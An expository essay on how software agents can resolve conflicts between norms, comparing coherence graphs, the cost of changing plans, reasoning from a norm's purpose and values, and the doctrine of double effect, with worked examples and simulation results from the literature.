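| links to their own norms | 0.33 + 0.10 | 0.30 + 0.27 |
| support within the pair | 1 | 1 |
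| conflicts with the other pair | 4 | 4 |
| **coherence** | **5.43** | **5.57** |

The agent follows the two bans and uses neither server, although the obligation is the most important single norm. (The definition also counts the link between the two rejected instances. The published totals omit it, but including it would add 1 to both columns and leave the result the same.)

This seems the right choice during a security threat, but the margin is very small and depends on leaving out the agent's beliefs. The agent must have had beliefs that triggered these norms, such as that the slow server is under maintenance and that the page belongs to an academic. If we add these beliefs with full certainty and use the published weights, the obligation and the permission score 6.77 and the two bans score 6.73, so the agent uses the fast server despite the threat. The bans lose because the general ban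 has no activation condition, so only one belief supports it, with a weight of 1/2, while two beliefs with weights of 1/3 support each of the other norms.

A weak desire would also reverse the original result. If the owner wants the page on the fast server with strength 0.05, the desire adds 0.05 three times to the score of the obligation and the permission, because it supports the obligation and conflicts with both bans. A designer would probably not want a mild preference for faster loading to override a security rule.

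Criado and colleagues tested the method in simulations with one permission and one prohibition. They compared it with a fixed order by importance and with a *conditional* order, which averages importance, ease and any other relevant numbers. Each experiment had 1,000 runs with random values. The table shows how often each method chose a norm it should have avoided.

| The agent chose a norm that | Coherence | Fixed order | Conditional order |
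|---|---|---|---|
| it could not comply with | 22.8% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| was not addressed to it | 14.3% | 33.3% | 23.8% |
| had expired | 8.8% | 51.9% | 21.0% |
| went against the owner's wishes | 1.6% | 49.0% | 6.0% |

The first row covers all runs of its experiment. The second covers the runs where at least one of the two norms was addressed to the agent, the third covers the runs where the permission had expired, and the fourth covers the runs where the owner wanted the fast server.

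Coherence does best in every row, partly because it sometimes makes no choice. In the first experiment it left about a quarter of the conflicts unresolved, and these runs could not count as mistakes. When it did choose, about 30% of its choices were norms that the agent could not comply with. This is still better than the other two methods, but close to the 32.5% that Criado and colleagues report for always picking the easier norm.

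Declining to choose can be sensible for an agent that has time to wait, delegate the task or ask for a change in the rules, but it doesn't help Alice much at ten to eight, when she has little time left. The simulations used the agent's estimates as the true probabilities, so they don't show how the method performs when those estimates are wrong.

The method resolved nearly all the conflicts in larger random sets of up to twenty instances. Finding the best set exactly is again slow for large problems, but faster approximate methods exist.

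The graph contains no intentions, which is a more basic limitation of the method for an agent that has already made plans. The agent works out its intentions afterwards from its beliefs and desires. The method would therefore give Alice the same answer on the bus as at home, unless she wanted something different by then.

### Turning back on the way to the theatre

One could instead add the cost of changing plans to the cost of breaking norms. Let *I* be the agent's current set of intentions and *I*′ the set it would have after the change. The number of plans it has to cancel or make is |*I* △ *I*′|, which counts the intentions that belong to one set but not the other. If each such change costs *r*, the agent minimises

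W(*D*) + *r* × |*I* △ *I*′|,

where W(*D*) is still the total weight of the norms it drops.

Suppose Alice intends to go to the theatre and then write the paper. Her superior has validly allowed her to delay the paper, so delaying it isn't a breach. For simplicity, assume each of her other norms has a weight of 1.

| What Alice does | Breaches | Plans changed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| theatre, then the paper | 2 | 0 | 2 |
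| theatre, delays the paper | 2 | 1 | 2 + *r* |
| hospital and dinner, delays the paper | 1 | 4 | 1 + 4*r* |

The choice that breaks the fewest norms also requires the largest change of plan, because Alice must cancel both her intentions and form two new ones. She should switch only if *r* is less than 1/4. If she hadn't planned anything yet, the totals for the three options would be 2 + 2*r*, 2 + *r* and 1 + 2*r*, and the hospital and the dinner would have the lowest total for any *r* below 1. With *r* above 1, the agent would start to neglect norms just to avoid planning for them, so *r* should be well below the weight of any norm that matters.

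Counting changed plans is as crude as counting norms, and it would be better to estimate the cost of each change. At noon, cancelling the theatre costs Alice little more than a moment's thought. At half past seven, it costs her a second bus fare and perhaps an hour. Two other costs need more care:

- The price of a theatre ticket that she can't return is not a cost of changing her plans, because she has spent the money whatever she does next.
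- Bob will be more upset if he is already waiting outside the theatre. But this makes breaking the promise worse, so it belongs in the weight of that norm. If Alice also includes it in *r*, she counts it twice.

Thinking about whether to change plans also takes time. The design by Bratman and colleagues therefore uses a filter, which rejects options that are incompatible with the agent's existing plans before the agent weighs them. An override lets certain options through for consideration. On the bus, Alice could ignore a message suggesting coffee but answer a call from the hospital. She can tell the two apart by looking at who is contacting her, which takes no deliberation. She will keep reconsidering her evening if the override lets too much through, and she will miss the news that her mother is getting worse if it lets too little through.

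### The advantage of being first

An agent that protects its plans favours whichever norm it adopted first. Suppose Alice's mother had rung before Bob reminded her about the play. Alice would have planned the visit, and her filter would have rejected the theatre. The order of the two phone calls would have changed where she spent the evening, even though her promises and their weights were the same.

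This seems a poor reason to disappoint one person instead of another. It also favours whoever asks first. A boss who assigns work for every evening in June could claim all of Alice's time before her friends can ask for any of it. Making a bad decision also doesn't make it a good one. If Alice ought to have chosen the hospital at noon, her intention to go to the theatre was a mistake, and it is hard to see why it should count in the theatre's favour at one o'clock.

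Tenenbaum argues in *Minimalism about Intention* that intentions should have a far more modest role in the theory of rational choice, and that the main role should return to actions. On a view like this, it might matter that Alice has travelled halfway across town, but not that she had decided to make the trip.

On the other hand, an agent that gives no weight to its plans may never carry any of them out. If the theatre and the hospital matter about equally to Alice, every message from Bob or her mother could change her decision, and she might spend the whole evening on buses. Other people also rely on her plans. Bob can't arrange to meet her if she may change her mind at any moment. When two norms are equal or incomparable, she needs some way to choose, and keeping to her existing plan is better than tossing another coin each time she thinks about it.

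These arguments support a fairly limited preference for existing plans. An intention should settle ties and near-ties, and beyond that its weight should match what would actually be lost by changing it. At noon, when Alice has only made a decision, a slightly stronger claim from her mother should be enough to change it. Once she is on the bus, changing her plan should take a stronger claim, though a real emergency should still be enough. This makes the objection about the order of the calls much weaker, because the first norm gets a large advantage only after someone has acted on it.

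Some unfairness would remain, because an agent can create these costs on purpose. Suppose Alice expects her mother to ring at six but would rather see the play, so she leaves at half past five to make it too late to turn back. She is like Corporal O'Reilly, who turned on the heat and then pleaded that he couldn't obey the Major. The journey back would take just as long if she had left early by chance, so it still affects what she should do now, but she can't use it as an excuse to her mother for not coming.

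## What a norm is for, and whether its breach is intended

People who issue a norm usually want it to achieve or protect something. An agent that knows this purpose can sometimes see that following the norm would defeat it. The agent then has a reason to drop that norm instead of the one it conflicts with.

Judges reason in a similar way when they interpret a rule by its purpose, which lawyers call purposive interpretation. H. L. A. Hart's example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. Suppose somebody has a heart attack in the park, and an ambulance crew has a duty to help. The rule's wording conflicts with this duty, because an ambulance is a vehicle. But if the council made the rule to keep people in the park safe, shutting out the ambulance would defeat that purpose. A judge who interprets the rule this way will conclude that it doesn't cover an ambulance answering a call.

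This amounts to curtailing the rule. Curtailment normally needs a priority to determine which norm to narrow, but here the rule's purpose provides that priority, so nobody has to rank the council against the ambulance service.

### Reasoning from values

Bench-Capon and Modgil, in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning* (2017), want software agents to do this for themselves. Some designers of multi-agent systems remove forbidden acts from the list of things an agent can do. Bench-Capon and Modgil compare this to putting bollards at the park entrance, which keep out every vehicle, including the ambulance.

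Their agents instead have a ranked set of values, such as safety. To choose an action, an agent works out what could happen next, given what other agents might do at the same time, and which values each outcome would promote or set back. Each effect on a value gives the agent an argument for or against an action. The arguments attack each other as in Dung's theory, but an attack fails if the attacking argument's value ranks below that of the argument it attacks.

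In their worked case, you are driving in Britain, where the law requires you to keep left, and something is blocking your lane. A car is coming the other way, and both of you can stop safely. The law serves two values, progress and safety. Each driver has five options, which makes 25 combinations:

| You | The other driver | What suffers |
|---|---|---|
| continue or slow down | does anything | your progress and safety |
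| stop | does anything | your progress |
| change lane | continues or slows down | progress and safety of both |
| change lane | stops | the other driver's progress |
| change lane | changes lane | the other driver's progress and safety |
| change lane | mounts the pavement | perhaps the safety of pedestrians |
| mount the pavement | does anything | perhaps the safety of pedestrians |

Keeping left means either hitting the obstacle or stopping behind it, so obeying the law sets back at least one of the values it serves. Changing lane is safe only if the other driver stops. Most people put safety first, so they wait. Once the road is clear, they should cross into the other lane, since this harms nobody. Mounting the pavement would also get them past, but it is a worse way to break the law because somebody might be walking there. The values therefore help determine when and how to break the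 norm.

The Highway Code lists passing parked vehicles as an exception to keeping left. This fits an idea that Bench-Capon and Modgil take from the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought wise people work through a hard case once and then keep the answer as a rule for similar cases. In a later paper, *Norms and Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, they represent such exceptions as arguments that attack an attack.

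A ranking of values would also help the warehouse worker whose three duties on Friday overrode one another in a circle. The talk and the first-aiders' meeting both serve safety, and unloading the lorry serves the business. If safety ranks higher, unloading the lorry gives way to the other two duties. She can then choose between the talk and the meeting by authority.

### Arguing over rewards and punishments

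An agent may understand what a norm is for and still not care. *Argumentation based Resolution of Conflicts Between Desires and Normative Goals* (Modgil and Luck, 2009) treats norms as goals of the whole system, which can conflict with what an individual agent wants. Enforcement agents offer rewards and threaten punishments, and the agents then argue about whether these are reason enough to comply.

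In their example, an agent is going to a conference in Hawaii. It wants to stay on Waikiki beach, but a norm requires a cheap hotel. The agents first have to agree on the facts, such as whether the weather will be hot enough for the beach. The argument then goes like this:

1. The agent proposes the beach. A system agent proposes the cheap hotel and argues that norms come before desires.
2. The agent replies that its own desire should come first in this case, because the project has plenty of money left. This argument succeeds.
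3. An enforcement agent threatens to refuse funding for a meeting in Leipzig that the agent intends to attend. The agent would still rather have the beach, so it accepts the punishment.
4. Another enforcement agent offers a laptop, which the agent also intends to get. The agent prefers the laptop to the beach and books a cheap room.

Rewards and punishments work differently in the graph of arguments. The agent can't have both the laptop and the beach, so the arguments for them attack each other. The punishment attacks the argument for the beach, but that argument doesn't attack the punishment, and the agent can end up with both the beach and the punishment.

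Only step 2 concerns the norm's purpose, which is presumably to save the project money. The agent wins that argument, and the system then gives it a laptop that may well cost more than the cheap hotel saves. The agent changes its mind because of how much it wants a laptop, which is unrelated to the norm's purpose.

Modgil and Luck believe their approach could also resolve conflicts between norms. It would work poorly for Alice, because her boss can threaten her holiday and Bob can offer her dinner, but her mother, who is in a hospital bed, has little to offer or threaten. However, they also let an agent argue that breaking a norm would be better for the system as a whole. This seems the more valuable part of their framework, because it lets an agent challenge a norm without having to make bigger offers or threats than others.

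### Five norms and two purposes

An agent could try to defeat as few of the norms' purposes as possible, instead of dropping as few norms as possible.

Suppose a school caretaker has five duties on the day of the summer fair, three for raising money and two for fire safety.

| Duty | Time | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| set up the stalls | 9:00–10:30 | money |
| test the fire alarm | 10:00–12:00 | fire safety |
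| serve lunch | 11:30–13:00 | money |
| check the fire doors | 12:30–14:30 | fire safety |
| run the raffle | 14:00–15:00 | money |

Each duty overlaps with the next one, so the conflict graph is a single chain. It has four maximal sets:

| The caretaker keeps | Norms dropped | Purposes defeated |
|---|---|---|
| stalls, lunch, raffle | 2 | fire safety |
| alarm, doors | 3 | money |
| stalls, doors | 3 | none |
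| alarm, raffle | 3 | none |

Dropping the fewest norms means doing nothing at all about fire safety. By dropping one more, the caretaker can do something for both purposes.

Counting defeated purposes is less sensitive to how people word the norms. If the fire officer split the alarm test into three duties, as Bob did with the theatre, the largest set would change, but the number of defeated purposes would stay the same in every row.

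But people can split purposes too. The head teacher might say that the stalls pay for books, the lunch for a school trip and the raffle for a new roof, which makes four purposes including fire safety. Keeping the stalls, lunch and raffle then defeats only fire safety, while the two mixed options each defeat two purposes, so the caretaker would again neglect the alarm and the doors. If someone instead described all five duties as serving the good of the pupils, no option would defeat any purpose.

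So counting purposes answers only part of the objection about wording. The count no longer depends on how issuers divide up their norms, but it does depend on how they describe their aims. This is some improvement, because a fact often settles whether two aims are separate. If all the money goes into one account and the school can spend it on whatever it likes, the head teacher has one purpose, however many uses she lists. If donors gave the raffle prizes on condition that the proceeds go to the roof, paying for the roof is a separate purpose.

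The count also doesn't measure how far a purpose is achieved. The raffle might bring in £1,000 and the stalls £50, but either is enough for "money" not to count as defeated. The count also gives raising money and preventing a fire equal weight.

Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, avoid the last problem by ranking purposes. In their example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. The norms of the parents and the manufacturer forbid the home to call the police, and the law requires it to. The norms against calling serve five values, namely responsibility, privacy, autonomy, the good of consumers, and health. The law serves only legality and health.

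Liao and colleagues assume a ranking with legality at the top and health at the bottom. On their "democratic" test, one set of values is at least as good as another if, for every value in the other set, it contains one that ranks at least as high. The set of two values wins over the set of five because it includes legality, so the home calls the police. On their "elitist" test the two sides tie, because both include health and nothing ranks below it. The result depends on a ranking that many parents would reject, and on which test the designer picks.

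### When a purpose becomes an excuse

An agent can reason from purposes only if it knows them, and issuers often don't state them. Even when they do, a norm may have several. The council might have banned vehicles from the park to keep it safe, to keep it quiet or to protect the grass, and councillors who voted for the ban may have had different reasons. An electric scooter is quiet but can still hit a child, so whether the ban should cover it depends on which purpose mattered.

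Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest using a society's court decisions and moral tales to learn how it ranks its values. But the tales don't all support the same ranking. In the fable, the ant refuses to feed the grasshopper, who sang all summer. In the parable of the prodigal son, the father takes back a son who has wasted his inheritance. Bench-Capon and Modgil represent both stories with the same diagram, in which the ant puts justice first and the father puts mercy first. They accept that more than one ranking may be morally acceptable.

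The more serious worry is that an agent can use purposes to excuse almost any breach. Suppose the ant has agreed to pay the grasshopper for singing, but the harvest fails and the ant will starve if it pays. Bench-Capon and Modgil quote Thomas Aquinas, who held that a person in urgent need may lawfully take someone else's property, and conclude that the ant could justify breaking the agreement. They add in a footnote that the same passage would justify the grasshopper's stealing from the ant. Each can appeal to the value of life to break a norm that protects the other.

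Some norms exist because people judge their own cases badly. A driver who is late for work may sincerely believe that 50 miles an hour is safe on an empty street. If the speed limit bound only the drivers who agreed with it, it would prevent few accidents. One of its purposes is to stop drivers from deciding for themselves what speed is safe, and a driver who takes the limit's purposes seriously has to include this one.

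A reasonable policy would let the agent depart from the wording only when following it would defeat every purpose the issuer could plausibly have had, and would require the agent to report the breach afterwards. The ambulance crew passes this test, since shutting them out wouldn't make the park safer and a few minutes of noise matters little compared with saving a life, but the late driver doesn't. Some bad excuses would still get through, but the issuer would at least hear about them.

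### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

Two agents can break the same norm with different intentions. Under the doctrine of double effect, which Dennis (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, traces to Catholic theology, it matters whether an agent intends a harm as a means to its goal or only foresees the harm as a side effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, state five conditions for an action to be acceptable:

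- Nothing forbids the action itself.
- The good it does exceeds the harm by more than some set amount.
- The agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones.
- The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
- If there are bad effects, the agent would rather not have had to act.

They leave the last condition out of their formal version because it requires difficult reasoning about what the agent would have preferred.

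Alice can resolve the conflict between Bob and her mother by taking the bus to the hospital, which breaks her promise to Bob. She can't reach him, so he waits outside the theatre for an hour. Suppose that in one case she goes because her mother is lonely, and in a second case she goes because her mother dislikes Bob and will be delighted to learn that he is standing in the rain.

Each plan breaks one norm and wastes the same hour of Bob's time. But suppose Bob falls ill and cancels. The first plan still works, while the second fails because it depends on Bob being disappointed. If instead Alice can warn Bob, she has every reason to do so under the first plan and a reason not to under the second. The doctrine allows the first plan, provided the visit does enough good, and rules out the second.

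Many people judge cases this way. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite a large study by Marc Hauser and others in which people's choices in moral dilemmas followed the doctrine, whatever their ethical views or background. This is a good reason to represent the distinction in a machine that must explain its choices to people, though it doesn't show that the distinction is sound.

### Does the intention change what Alice may do?

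Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that whether an act is permissible does not depend on the agent's intention. In *Self-Defense* (1991), she imagines a pilot who has been ordered to bomb a town with a munitions factory and a children's hospital, and who asks whether he may drop the bombs. She thinks it would be very strange to answer that it depends on whether he would be aiming to destroy the factory or to kill the children. He wants to know about the target and the victims, and he can't learn about them by examining his own intentions.

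The doctrine faces the same objection in Alice's case. Suppose her mother really needs her, and Alice knows she would be visiting out of spite. If her intention makes the visit wrong, she ought to stay away, and her mother spends the evening alone because of Alice's bad motive.

T. M. Scanlon, in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), explains why the doctrine may still seem right. People use moral principles both to decide what they may do and to criticise how someone decided. He thinks intentions usually matter only for the criticism. On this view, Alice may visit her mother whatever her reason, because her mother's need justifies the visit. If she goes out of spite, Bob can fairly think less of her, but he can't say she should have come to the theatre.

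Defenders of the doctrine have several replies, one of which is that intentions affect what people do next. Somebody who intends a harm will take further steps to make sure it happens, as Alice would by not warning Bob. Scanlon can accept this, since he allows that an intention may be evidence of what a person will do, but then it is the later actions that matter.

In a 1989 paper on the doctrine, Warren Quinn instead located the wrong in how the agent treats the victim. Bob suffers in the first plan because Alice can't be in two places, whereas in the second she uses him. That seems to give him an extra complaint, even though he gets equally wet in both. This is probably the best defence, but it doesn't show that Alice should leave her mother alone.

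Another reply is that Alice's act is permissible if some acceptable plan would justify it, whatever she actually intends. Thomson's pilot may drop the bombs if destroying the factory is important enough to justify the deaths, and he can work this out without examining his motives. This makes the doctrine usable as advice, but it means accepting that the spiteful visit is permissible.

The opposite objection is that the doctrine forbids too little. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) notes that the doctrine still allows harmful actions as long as the agent doesn't intend the harm. The requirement that the good outweigh the harm limits this, but an agent can also describe its intention in whatever way makes the action permissible. Alice might claim that she intended only to amuse her mother and that Bob's wet, hour-long wait was a side effect. The condition about means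 helps here, because her mother's amusement depends on Bob's wait, whatever Alice says she intended.

### Can a program tell the difference?

The methods in the earlier sections don't represent this distinction. A conflict graph records which norms Alice drops, and both of her plans drop the same one. In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) let norms depend on what agents believe and have the agent minimise weighted violations, so two decisions that violate the same norms would still get the same score.

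An example in *Normative Practical Reasoning via Argumentation and Dialogue*, by Shams, De Vos and colleagues, happens to contain both kinds of breach. An employee has used company funding and must therefore attend a meeting. In one plan she misses it because she has to be at an interview. In another she is on strike, and the program defines the goal of striking partly as not attending the meeting. Each plan achieves two goals and violates one norm, so Shams and colleagues rank them as equally good.

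Programs built for double effect represent the distinction, but they judge single actions and don't choose among sets of norms. In the Juno system, which Dennis describes, the designer lists the intended consequences of each action. A single action can't have different intended consequences on different occasions, so Alice's two visits would have to appear as separate actions.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord attach intentions to an agent at a particular time, so their logic can express both of Alice's plans. To test whether a harm is a means, their program deletes every statement about the things involved in the harm and checks whether the good effect still follows. (The printed formula keeps those statements and deletes the others, which must be a slip.) If the harm is "Bob waits in the rain", the program deletes Bob. Alice's mother still gets company under the first plan but no longer gets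 her amusement under the second, which is the right result. But if the harm is "Alice lets Bob down", the program also deletes Alice, and nobody visits the hospital under either plan. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition is less intuitive when the two effects involve the same things, but say it still works.

The logic of intention can also erase the distinction. In many logics, an agent that intends one thing also intends whatever necessarily follows from it. If going to the hospital necessarily means missing the play, Alice would intend to miss the play under both plans. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) calls this the problem of side-effects and points out that somebody can intend one thing without intending another they know is equivalent.

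Double effect is also hard to apply when norms conflict directly, as the sheriff's two orders do. Its first condition is that nothing forbids the action itself, and the act that one norm requires fails this condition because the other norm forbids it. The doctrine works better for indirect conflicts. Nobody has forbidden Alice to visit a hospital, so the program can treat the broken promise to Bob as a bad effect of the visit.

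A designer could combine the two approaches by weighing whole plans instead of sets of norms, and giving a larger penalty to any breach that the plan uses as a means. Suppose the promise to Bob has weight 1, the promise to her mother has weight 1.5, and the penalty for a breach equals the promise's weight, doubled if the breach is used as a means. The kind visit then has a penalty of 1, going to the theatre has a penalty of 1.5, and the spiteful visit has a penalty of 2.

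A program that chooses among plans can choose the kind visit, which uses the same bus and ranks best. If it compared only the spiteful visit with the theatre, it would send Alice to the theatre, the result that made the doctrine look absurd. The extra penalty would change where Alice goes only if no plan like the kind visit were available, for instance if her mother didn't want company and only Bob's disappointment would please her. Going to the theatre then seems right.
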